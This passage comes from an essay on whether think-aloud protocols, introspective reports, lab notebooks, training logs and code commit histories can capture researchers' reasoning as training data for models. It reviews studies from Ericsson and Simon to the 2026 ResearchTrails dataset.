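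People instructed to describe or explain, by contrast, performed significantly better than the silent groups. Every kind of report tended to make people slower. One of the three researchers was testing his own theory, but the results matched what it had predicted thirty years earlier, including the difference between thoughts and explanations.

Thinking aloud can have large effects on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four tasks and compared silent work with several kinds of verbal report. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no significant effect on anagrams, on a test of visual patterns, or on the four tasks combined.

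Ericsson and Simon's theory can account for the addition result. Their book had warned that talking would disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory, and a person who is speaking can't keep rehearsing partial sums. But the gambles were already in a form that is easy to say, and the students were told to report their thoughts without explaining them, so under the theory accuracy should have stayed the same. Only six students did each task under each condition, so the evidence is modest. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for reactivity in each task instead of relying on the theory. They also suspected that experimenters who found reactivity tended to drop the method without publishing, which would be another case of the file drawer problem.

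Reactivity, the change that thinking aloud causes in the thinking itself, may be less of a problem for people who want training data than for psychologists. A psychologist wants to know how people think silently, so an improvement caused by the instruction to explain spoils the experiment. A team collecting examples for a model might be pleased to record a researcher who reasons better because she has to explain herself. The videos in which Neel Nanda explained his research decisions may show somewhat more deliberate research than he does in silence.

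The improvement may not extend to experts, however. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which practising psychologists made two series of clinical judgements, and an experimenter asked some of them to explain particular cases during the second. Those psychologists took two or three times as long as they did in silence, and a formula fitted to their judgements in one series predicted their judgements in the other less well than it did for psychologists who weren't asked to explain. Ericsson and Simon took this to mean that explaining had turned a judgement made largely by recognition into a more deliberate one. If an experienced alignment researcher is asked to justify each step, the record may show her working in a way she normally doesn't.

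### The Game of 24

Classic protocol studies had one or a few participants because coding a transcript takes so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) used language models to code the transcripts and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. Participants played the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers between 1 and 13 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

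An invented example shows what the coding has to capture. The numbers are 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the player says:

> Seven and five, twelve. Twelve twos are twenty-four, but then I've still got the four. There must be some dividing in this. Four over two is two, so twelve times two.

A state is the set of numbers still available, and an operator combines two of them. The graph starts at {2, 4, 5, 7} and goes to {2, 4, 12} and then {4, 24}, which is a dead end because the 4 is left over. The player returns to {2, 4, 12}, divides to reach {2, 12}, and multiplies to reach {24}. These four operations and one return cover everything she said except the remark about dividing. The graph omits that remark because it changes no numbers, although it probably got her out of the dead end. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a real example, in which a player said that there had to be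 some multiplication.

One study recruited 700 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. It asked 640 of them to say out loud everything that went through their minds and gave the other 60 no such instruction. Comparing the groups measured reactivity, which is whether thinking aloud changes how people solve problems. After two practice problems, which repeated until they got them right, participants had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. They earned $6.35 plus ten cents for every problem solved, and the median time was 34 minutes.

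A detector checked the sound level every 20 seconds and prompted quiet participants to say more. After each problem, participants rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who chose the middle of the five-point scale or lower got another reminder. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, and the researchers excluded them. They also excluded a smaller number of other recordings, mostly from people who had said nothing useful on at least half of their problems. This left 4,947 trials from 541 people.

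Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribed the recordings. A language model, given ten examples that the researchers had coded themselves, then translated each transcript into a short computer program that built the graph. An automatic checker ran the program and looked for impossible steps, such as using a number that wasn't available or getting a sum wrong. If it found any, the language model had up to five attempts to correct them.

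To check the graphs, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. They compared graphs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another and divides by the size of the graphs. All seven language models agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. For the best models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ranges of model-human and human-human agreement overlapped a good deal. The researchers used Claude's graphs because they had the fewest errors. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials, so the full set would have taken about 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

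Participants who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for the silent group on the same problems. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), but the silent group had only 60 people, so a small loss of accuracy remains quite possible. Thinking aloud did slow people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds per problem to 125.1 (p = 0.008).

The researchers also asked whether talking changed which problems people found hard, which might indicate that they were solving them differently. When the researchers split the talkers into two groups, the groups' success rates across problems correlated at 0.83. The correlation between talkers and silent participants was 0.79, and the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that talking doesn't change which problems are hard, but weaker evidence that it doesn't change people's reasoning, since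 the same problems may be hard for people using different methods.

People solved 20% of the 29 problems that required division and 59% of the rest. Unlike the scores, the graphs show that in 47% of the failures on the division problems, the person never tried to divide. They also show that participants used the same short sequences of operations far more often than a program choosing legal moves at random.

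They worked backwards from 24, for instance by asking how to make a 12, in only 9% of trials. They solved 65% of the problems on which they set one such subgoal, against 53% when they set none. This link between subgoals and success was weaker or disappeared in graphs from the two other models that had agreed best with the human coders, although those models also made many more errors. A model trained on automatically coded records will learn from the coder's judgements as well as the researcher's.

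### Whether the words add anything to the choices

An accurate transcript might still only repeat what a person's actions already show. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this with 72 people who reasoned aloud before each of 19 choices between two risky options. A cognitive model here is a short program that uses the probabilities and payoffs to calculate how likely the person is to choose each option.

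Different programs can fit the same set of a person's choices. One might compute a value for each option and compare the two. Another might first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option, and a third might apply a rule that depends on the case. Someone who sees only the choices can't easily tell which program is closest to what the person did, much as a reader of a paper can't tell how its author arrived at the method.

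The researchers had a language model propose programs, score them, and try to improve on the best so far. For each participant, they ran this search ten times with the choices alone and ten times with the choices and the transcripts, and kept the best program from each set. They judged the programs on ten choices that the language model had not seen, using the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the program gave to the choices the person made. A low score means the program predicts well without many parameters.

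The programs found with the transcripts scored better on average (p = 0.001) and for 59.7% of individual participants. For 69.4% of participants, using the transcript also led to a program from a different family. The most common change was from comparing two values directly to first combining the information within each option.

The better predictions are the more solid finding, because they show that the words contained information about later choices. The 69.4% figure is hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches on the same choices would end in different families. A language model that writes programs with some randomness would presumably switch families for some people even without seeing a transcript. Still, this is the most direct evidence from think-aloud studies that a person's running commentary helps to identify how she decides, which is the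 hope behind process records.

### From three minutes to several months

All of this evidence comes from tasks that take minutes and whose rules the experimenter wrote. Simon and Newell acknowledged that although their theory explained how people searched a problem space once someone had specified it, they had only fragmentary ideas about how people came up with the space.

They gave the example of a tennis club that has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants to know the smallest number of matches it can arrange. Searching through the possible draws is hopeless, but someone who notices that every match eliminates one player knows immediately that the answer is 108. The important thinking is choosing how to see the problem, and it is over before an analyst could draw the first box of the graph. Simon and Newell denied that searching a known space is trivial, since people still find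 these puzzles hard after solving one. But research involves much more of the thinking that goes into choosing how to see a problem.

In her fourth log entry, for example, the bracket researcher gave up looking for a neuron that tracked nesting depth and asked what would break if she removed an attention head. Removing a head isn't a way of searching through neurons, so a coder who had listed the operators in advance would have no category for her decision. The coder could add the operator afterwards, but the graph would then show it as an option she already had, when she had to think of it herself. An automatic checker can reject impossible steps in the Game of 24 because every legal step can be listed, but nobody has such a list for research.

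Silence from participants is a bigger problem over months than over minutes. Almost a fifth of the three-minute recordings contained nothing usable, even with pay, a sound detector and repeated reminders. Researchers spend much of their time reading, writing code or thinking about something else, and reminding them every 20 seconds for half a year is not feasible. Experienced researchers' records would be the most useful, but Ericsson and Simon's account also implies that these researchers will have less to report, because more of their steps have become automatic.

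The steps also differ in scale. Simon and Newell estimated from their protocols that a solver visits about ten knowledge states a minute. At that rate, a researcher who thought aloud for six hours a day would pass through 3,600 states a day and 360,000 in a hundred working days. Automatic coding might cope with the volume, but a decision to drop an approach after two weeks may depend on dozens of small disappointments that the researcher never mentions together. There is no obvious way to record such a decision in a transcript divided into steps of a few seconds.

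An obvious remedy is to ask the researcher about the decision afterwards, but this relies on her memory. Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in the retrospective reports for all four of their tasks, even though the students gave the reports immediately after each problem. A researcher reconstructing a month's work has far more to forget, and she can infer from the finished result which parts ought to have mattered. Ericsson and Simon's preference for reports about particular events suggests asking soon and about a single decision.

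The method probably transfers best to short, bounded pieces of research, such as the hour after an unexpected result. The researcher then has a specific result to look at and a few things to try next, and she can talk while she decides. Entries 5 and 6 of the bracket log, where she doubted the coin-flip result and thought of a check, would fit into such a session. Her choice to study brackets would not fit, and she may have made it weeks earlier without realizing it was a choice.

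## What experts fail to report about their own reasoning

If someone later asks the bracket researcher why she chose brackets, she will have an answer, as people nearly always do. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people remember such reasons or guess what they must have been.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people's explanations of their own choices can be guesses. They describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried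 glance.

Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people were following the shopper's habit of holding off until they have seen everything. They found the effect by accident, after failing to influence choices through the smell of the clothes.

Another of their experiments suggests where people get the reasons they give. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted that it would have increased the impact too.

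In Nisbett and Wilson's study, readers' reports of what had influenced them matched what outsiders guessed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who are asked what caused their responses apply a general theory about causes, and are right only when that theory happens to be right. If this holds for researchers, their explanations of their own decisions may add little to a training set, because a model trained on thousands of papers can already predict the reasons researchers usually give.

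Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In a report on four experiments of this type, Wilson applied the conclusion to people's accounts of what caused their behaviour, which are only part of what people say about their thinking.

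Nisbett and Wilson also relied on an experiment in problem solving, which is closer to research than judging stockings is. Norman Maier, who published it in 1931, hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. They explained it with remarks such as "It just dawned on me". Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be no help. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

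### Asking about causes, and asking late

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these experiments gave people little reason or opportunity to consult their memories. Interviewers often asked after a delay, when the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. They also asked questions that anyone could answer by guessing, such as why a participant had accepted more electric shock than average. Some questions asked for information that could not have been in memory, such as how a passage would have affected a reader if it had been different, or why a participant behaved differently from a group he never met.

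Nisbett and Wilson listed some things that people do know about their own minds, including the focus of their attention, their plans, their evaluations and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that these are what people report when they think aloud.

Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's results. People who described the solution as arriving in one step didn't report the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. They thought that a hint which leads straight to the answer may pass through short-term memory too briefly to be reported, and they explained sudden insight in a similar way. Nisbett and Wilson had cited the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. Such stories are told from memory, often many years later. In a 1937 study by Durkin, people thinking aloud over block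 puzzles also reported sudden insights, but their transcripts always contained the steps that had led up to them.

When people say what they are doing as they do it, their words and actions usually agree. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon's *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) still distinguishes thoughts voiced during a task from explanations of it. The paper replies to Peter Smagorinsky, who held that putting thinking into speech brings it to a new level of articulation.

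Ericsson and Simon's reply successfully defends what people say while they work, but it doesn't recover what they leave out. If a shopper in the stocking survey had thought aloud, she might have said honestly that one pair felt smoother and another looked thin. But if she never attended to position, the main influence on her choice, the transcript would omit it. Ericsson and Simon accept this, and cite the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they hadn't shown that people would fail to report a process accurately if interrupted in the middle of it, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

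This omission is a serious problem for training a model, but the missing information can sometimes be recovered. If the record included the items' positions on the table and the shoppers' choices as well as their explanations, a model could learn from enough shoppers that they favour the right-hand side, even though no shopper had said so. It would also learn to give smoothness as the reason.

### Researchers and surgeons

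Ericsson and Simon compare practice, which makes an expert's steps automatic, to compiling a computer program. Compiling typically makes a program run about ten times as fast but hides its intermediate stages. They cite Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess grandmasters tended not to say aloud the information that led them directly to a move.

Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, had people at different levels of expertise design simulated experiments, analyse the data and explain how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were "largely inaccurate". Inaccurate statements were more common where people used more abstract processes, such as building a mental model or sizing up a situation. These processes are close to what people mean by research judgement.

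Earlier, Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, found that researchers used three broad strategies: starting from a strong prediction, from a complicated exploratory design that might turn up a pattern, or from the simplest designs possible. The participants described their strategies clearly but omitted at least 48% of the steps they took. So a researcher may describe her general approach well and still be a poor source on what she did at any given point.

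Writing on expertise often cites a figure of about 70% for the share of decisions that experts leave out when they describe a procedure. The figure comes from work on cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step and asks what she has to decide at each point, what the alternatives are and how she chooses between them. In a 2012 study by Richard Clark and colleagues, trauma surgeons who described from memory how to insert a shunt into a damaged leg artery omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

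The round number makes this evidence look much stronger than it is. Only four surgeons gave unaided descriptions from memory. The list of necessary steps came from a cognitive task analysis with one surgeon, which another surgeon approved. A step counted as omitted if it was on that list but a surgeon didn't mention it. The percentage also depends on how finely the interviewer divides the task, so it isn't directly comparable with Feldon's 48%.

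The surgeons could describe what they had left out when a structured interview drew it out of them. The interview asked about decisions afterwards, which is the kind of question Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. But a review by Feldon (2007) found that instruction based on such interviews is more effective than instruction based on what experts freely recall. Like a student, a model in training could benefit from a good account of when to clamp an artery, even if the surgeon who gave it doesn't decide that way herself.

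### What the keystrokes showed

Recording what experts do avoids relying on their own accounts of it. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, collected both kinds of record from the same people. They asked four professors who specialised in memory, six professors from other areas of psychology and 30 undergraduates to investigate the spacing effect, the tendency to remember material better when study sessions are spread out. One theory held that spaced sessions link a memory to more varied surroundings, so some are likely to match those at the test. Another held that the mind uses the intervals between sessions to estimate how long it will need the information.

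The participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the number of repetitions and the delay before the test, which allowed almost 400,000 possible experiments. They predicted the result of each experiment they chose, and the computer produced a simulated result. They had up to 40 minutes. The computer logged every keystroke, and the participants thought aloud throughout.

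Schunn and Anderson assessed 13 skills, seven from the participants' settings and predictions, two from their running commentary, and four from the conclusions they gave aloud at the end.

| Behaviour | Evidence | Memory specialists (4) | Other professors (6) | Students with higher maths scores (14) | Other students (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | Commentary | All | All | 64% | 6% |
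| Average rate of breaking basic rules for choosing values | Keystrokes | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment in which every score was above 90% or below 10% | Keystrokes | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Supported a conclusion about a theory with opinion alone | Final conclusions | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |

The groups of experts were so small that a single person makes up 17% of the other professors, and Schunn and Anderson marked differences as notable at the unusually loose threshold of p < 0.2. The differences between professors and students are large enough to be credible despite this, but those between the two groups of professors are much less certain.

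The commentary was informative even when it didn't mention the theories. In their first experiment, students who mentioned the theories mostly varied the settings with an obvious bearing on them. Students who didn't mention them mostly varied the number of repetitions, the setting at the top left of the screen, and their other choices roughly followed the order of the display. Either their commentary or their choices alone would have suggested that they weren't testing a theory, and the two together make it fairly clear.

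Schunn and Anderson used keystrokes to measure all three skills that they expected only memory specialists to have. For instance, the specialists more often varied the type of memory test because they knew that many effects appear on one type and not on another. They also chose delays in the same range as the gaps between study sessions, where one of the theories makes its most distinctive predictions. The specialists may still have been able to explain these choices, since Schunn and Anderson say only that these were the skills they could measure reliably.

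Actions can also be ambiguous. The memory specialists designed more complicated experiments than the other professors, and so did the undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson's explanation is that the specialists didn't need to keep things simple, whereas the students didn't know that they should. The two groups' choices would look similar in the keystrokes alone, so a model would also need the commentary, or the rest of each person's work, to learn when a complicated design is a good idea.

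### Laboratory meetings

People also explain their reasoning to colleagues without an experimenter asking them to. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in leading molecular biology laboratories, recording the weekly meetings and interviewing the scientists before and after them. Much of the reasoning took place between people. One scientist would present a surprising result, another would doubt the explanation, and a third would draw an analogy to something similar in a related gene or organism. Nearly all the analogies were to closely related biology, not to the distant subjects found in famous stories about discovery.

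When Dunbar later asked the scientists how they had arrived at an idea, they remembered the idea but seldom the analogies that had led to it. They had been able to put those analogies into words, since they had said them aloud in meetings, but they forgot them because they had no further use for them. This is the best argument for recording meetings as they happen, since an interview a few months later would have missed that reasoning. Meetings still leave some reasoning out, because scientists usually bring results they already think are worth discussing and may never mention a hunch they abandoned earlier in the week.

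### Knowing more than anyone can tell

Some skills would be missing from both interviews and meetings. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any riders know this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

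Polanyi was concerned with knowledge that people leave unsaid, and Nisbett and Wilson with the explanations people give for their own thinking without knowing its real causes. Both problems can affect training data. If a researcher's account omits a step, the model has to work out that step for itself, but if the account includes an invented reason, the model learns the wrong reason.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists rely on tacit knowledge. In a study published in 1974, he visited laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Published descriptions were available, but he found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff.

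Secrecy was part of the explanation, since some laboratories answered questions but volunteered nothing more. But people also passed on things they didn't know were important. The length of one electrical lead turned out to matter, and a builder could keep it short by copying the layout of a working machine. An interviewer could not have learned this from the original builder, who had no reason to mention it. A photograph of the apparatus would have recorded the length, but only a reader who already suspected the lead would have known to check it.

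Tacit knowledge can nevertheless be learnt from examples. Another of Polanyi's cases was recognising a face, which people do without being able to say how. Computers have now learnt to do it from large numbers of labelled photographs, without anyone first putting the skill into words. According to Schunn and Anderson's *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, the most common view in cognitive psychology is that expertise consists largely of recognising patterns particular to a field, and chess experts are thought to have learnt tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A model might learn a researcher's patterns in the same way, but it would need a similarly large number of examples, and an experienced researcher may have chosen only a few dozen projects.

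### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

Expert systems were programs that reasoned with if-then rules, which knowledge engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to diagnose bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists accepted 65% of its recommendations, a higher share than for any of the Stanford physicians who prescribed for the same cases. Interviews could therefore provide enough knowledge for a program to perform well in a narrow field. But they were slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this work at Stanford, described acquiring the knowledge as the bottleneck.

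William Clancey found another limit when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule kept the program from giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains developing teeth, but the program didn't include this reason because it could prescribe correctly without it. A student who had learnt only the rule couldn't judge when a dangerous infection might justify an exception. The physicians who supplied the rule could easily have explained it, so the missing reason wasn't tacit knowledge. The knowledge engineers had collected only what the program needed to act, much as the bracket researcher's paper contains her method but not the doubt that led to it.

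In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one drawn from consultation with a plant pathologist and one that a program had derived from several hundred diagnosed plants. The pathologist's rules gave the correct diagnosis for 71.8% of the test cases and the program's rules for 97.6%. This result favours recording experts' decisions over asking about them, at least for tasks like this one, where the cases are numerous, the possible answers are few and someone can say which answer was right. Choosing a research question meets none of these conditions.

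### Which parts of research leave a trace

Speech recorded while a researcher works should contain most of what she is consciously considering, including the hypothesis she is testing, the result she just obtained, her plan for the next hour and any doubts she is aware of. Recorded meetings add the arguments she makes only because a colleague objects.

A researcher's actions are a better source than her own account for habits she no longer thinks about. A long enough series of commands and results would show the ranges she chooses, the controls she always runs and when she usually gives up, even if she would describe these wrongly. A model could also pick up influences she never noticed, provided the recording includes them. If she reads a colleague's draft on paper and changes direction the next morning, a recording of her screen will contain the change but not its cause.

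Some of her thinking would appear in neither, such as her reason for looking at the length of the strings in entry 7 and probably her sense that brackets were worth studying. Experts also reject bad ideas quickly, perhaps because they recognise them as similar to something that failed before. A beginner might spend a week on such an idea and leave a full log of it, while the expert dismisses it without saying or typing anything.

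## Notebooks, logs and version histories

Much research leaves a record because the work couldn't go on without one. A biochemist writes down what went into each flask, an engineer leaves notes for the next shift, and a programmer saves every version of the code in case the new one breaks. Nobody has to prompt them to keep these records, which can run for months. But they write down what they or their colleagues will need, and often leave out their reasons, which they expect to remember.

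### Hans Krebs's notebooks

Herbert Simon, who had spent years studying people thinking aloud, turned to a record of this kind in the 1980s. He and Deepak Kulkarni wrote KEKADA, a program meant to retrace the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the liver makes urea, the compound that carries surplus nitrogen out of the body (*The processes of scientific discovery*, Kulkarni and Simon, 1988). Krebs did the work in Freiburg, where he arrived in April 1931, and published it in 1932, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *KREBS, Hans Adolf*.

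Krebs and a student, Kurt Henseleit, kept thin slices of liver alive in a solution, added one substance after another, and measured how much urea formed. When they added the amino acid ornithine together with ammonia, the slices made urea far faster than expected. The ornithine's own nitrogen, the obvious source, could not explain the extra urea, because a small amount of ornithine yielded much more urea than that nitrogen could supply. The ornithine therefore had to be coming out of the reaction intact. Krebs concluded that it takes up ammonia and carbon dioxide, becomes arginine, and turns back into ornithine when the arginine splits off urea.

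KEKADA predicts a range of results for each experiment it proposes. It could not run experiments on liver tissue, so a person supplied the results. If a result falls outside the expected range, the program next tries to explain it. It tests related substances to see whether they also produce the unexpected result, lists possible explanations, and chooses experiments that would distinguish between them. It does this with heuristics, rules of thumb that pair a condition with an action. Kulkarni and Simon asked which heuristics were specific to biochemistry or to Krebs, and thought enough of them were general for KEKADA to serve as a broader model of how scientists experiment.

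They credit a detailed study by the historian Frederic Holmes with making the project possible. Krebs's notebooks recorded the order of the experiments, the substances and the measurements, but few of the reasons. Holmes filled in many of the reasons by interviewing Krebs more than forty years after the discovery. Nisbett and Wilson would have distrusted answers given so late. The notebooks made Krebs's answers more reliable, because Holmes could ask about one experiment on one date, as Ericsson and Simon recommended, and because Krebs's account had to fit the recorded measurements.

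Kulkarni and Simon already knew the path KEKADA's rules had to produce, which makes its agreement with Krebs less impressive. The method would also be hard to repeat for thousands of researchers, because it depended on a historian who could spend years on it and a scientist willing to talk to him.

Marie Curie's notebooks document equipment failures and dead ends alongside her discoveries, and Einstein's working papers contain eight years of wrong turns before general relativity. Samsonau (2026) cites both in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* and argues that scientists largely lost the habit of preserving their thinking when the finished paper became the only unit of the scientific record.

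### A log for the next shift

Machine learning has at least one well-known public log. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, about the size of GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced that it was also releasing all its notes on the model's development, including a logbook of the day-to-day training, to help other researchers build on the work.

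The engineers on call wrote the 114-page log while they kept 992 processors working together. The final training run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. According to *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the log covers three months, so it also includes attempts made before that run. In a typical entry, the engineer identifies the run, describes what went wrong, and records what they tried and whether it helped.

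Much of the trouble was ordinary hardware failure. The rest came from the model, whose training loss would sometimes shoot up instead of falling. When it did, the engineers went back to a saved copy of the weights, reduced the size of each adjustment, and started again. They restarted training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Some fixes failed. They once switched to a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. They also noticed that the loss tended to blow up when the numbers in the network's last layer grew unusually large, and used this to choose which saved copy to restart from. According to notes on Glenn Lockwood's page *OPT-175B*, the processors were doing useful training for only an estimated 52% to 59% of the time.

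This is unusually good material for imitation learning. The entries record the situation, the action, the result and often the reason, which the next engineer needed to decide what to do. However, they are all about how to finish a job that someone had already chosen. A model could learn from them when to give up on a fix, and perhaps to look for a warning sign, as Meta's engineers did with the last layer, but not whether a 175-billion-weight copy of GPT-3 was worth running 992 processors for two months.

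Meta later released logbooks for the smaller models in the series too. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta open sources OPT-66B* called this the first time anyone in the AI industry had published such extensive notes with their models. Even a complete set of these logs covers only a few months of one team's work.

### Edits to a manuscript

Researchers also leave a record when they write up their results. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of nearly 62,000 changes to the text of five computer science preprints, collected over four months. It comes from the University of Minnesota group that later ran the pilot on researchers' whole workflow. To collect the changes, the group built a browser extension that records keystrokes in Overleaf, an online editor many scientists use to write papers together.

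This is close to what the Google engineer had proposed in 2023. Le, Wang and colleagues also had annotators read the changes and label each one with an intention, which the raw edits don't include. The fifteen possible intentions are grouped into planning, implementation and revision. For example, generating an idea is planning, inserting a citation is implementation, and correcting a scientific claim is revision.

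The annotators had to infer these intentions from the edits, which don't always make them clear. In the bracket paper, the researcher would have added the word "unseen" before "strings" at some point. A keystroke log would show a six-letter insertion. An annotator might reasonably label it a correction for accuracy or a change for clarity, but neither label would reveal that she had found the short test strings in her training set and built a new test. She had already made most of the decisions a model would need to learn from before she opened the manuscript.

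### From commits to decisions

Code is a better place to look for those decisions, at least in machine learning, because researchers write it throughout a project. Most of them use Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a set of files. Each save, called a commit, records the lines that changed, the author, the time and a short message. The whole history forms a repository, which researchers often publish on the website GitHub.

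Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tried to turn these histories into research trajectories, the ordered sequences of decisions people made in a project. To build their dataset, ResearchTrails, they started with 15,234 papers from the 2022 to 2025 meetings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and applied a series of filters.

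| Why they excluded a paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| No preprint listed on arXiv | 3,047 |
| No link to a repository in the main text | 6,068 |
| The repository's front page doesn't give the paper's title | 1,102 |
| Fewer than five commits in total | 1,098 |
| Fewer than five commits before the preprint appeared | 1,592 |
| Less than 30 days between the first commit and the preprint | 1,262 |
| Fewer than two commit messages with research-related words | 392 |
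| Fewer than five decisions found in the end | 55 |

The exclusions in these rows leave 618 papers, but the final dataset has 599. Unlisted exclusions, such as for restrictive licences, and small inconsistencies in the published counts probably explain the difference. By either count, about 4% of the papers remained.

Of the 5,037 papers that had a matching repository, more than half were excluded because the repository had fewer than five commits, either in total or before the preprint. Many researchers apparently work elsewhere and upload the code when it is ready, so the public repository lacks the project's history. The 599 papers that remain come from people who worked in the open or published a private history afterwards, and they may not be typical.

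For each surviving paper, software walked through the commits in order of time. It stored the full text of a file when the file first appeared, up to a size limit, and after that only the changes. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read this material in batches, together with the paper's title and abstract, and looked for decisions. A decision had to change one of three things:

- the method the paper proposes;
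- an experiment that evaluates it;
- an ablation, a test of how much one component or setting of the method matters.

A researcher may spread one decision over several commits or put several decisions in one commit. In the bracket project, for example, the researcher might have saved a function that averages a head's output, then a script that applies it to all sixteen heads, then a chart of the accuracies. The model would ideally merge these into a single decision to replace each head's output with its average. If the model couldn't determine what a commit was for, it put the commit on a list of open questions until a later one made the purpose clear.

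GPT-5.6 Sol judged 57% of the 117,852 commits irrelevant to research. It had to quote the code behind every decision, and a program rejected any decision whose quotation didn't exactly match the stored history. This check catches invented changes, but the model can still misread real ones. Scanning the commits took about 1.2 billion input tokens (words or fragments of words).

The result was 13,271 decisions, with between 5 and 205 per project and a median of 15. About half concerned experiments, 39% concerned the method and 9% were ablations. GPT-5.6 Sol also recorded what became of each decision. Of the total, 76.3% were retained to the end of the history, 11.5% were abandoned, and 12.1% were superseded by a later decision that did the same job. The dataset therefore includes roughly 3,100 discarded decisions, many of which probably never reached the papers.

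One of the projects became Tran and colleagues' 2024 paper *Accelerating Transformers with Spectrum-Preserving Token Merging*. It sped up image and text models by merging pieces of the input that carry similar information, which requires a rule for scoring how redundant each piece is. According to the extracted trajectory, the team went through several such rules early in 2024. On 3 April they adopted one that gives more weight to close neighbours, with a width that adapts to the layer. Over the next five weeks they tried going back to a simpler score for text, then a fixed width for images, then the reverse of their rule for setting the width. They returned to the 3 April rule each time, but the trajectory doesn't include what they saw that made them go back.

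### Guessing the next decision

Gong and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn anything from these trajectories that it couldn't learn from the finished papers. They gave a model an instruction and the first decisions in a project it hadn't seen, asked it to predict the next decision, and compared the prediction with what the researchers did.

GPT-5.6 Sol also did the comparing. It gave up to two points if the prediction concerned the same part of the project and up to two if it called for the same kind of action. The sum is a score from 0 to 4. The judge also rated whether the details agreed, but Gong and colleagues left that rating out, because they regard raising the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at each training step) to 16 and raising it to 32 as the same decision strategically. Their instructions to the judge include worked examples:

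| What the researchers did | What the model predicted | Same part | Same action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the batch size to 32 | Set the batch size to 128 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Replaced the training algorithm with AdamW | Compare AdamW with the present algorithm before choosing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Raised the batch size to 128 | Lower the batch size to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
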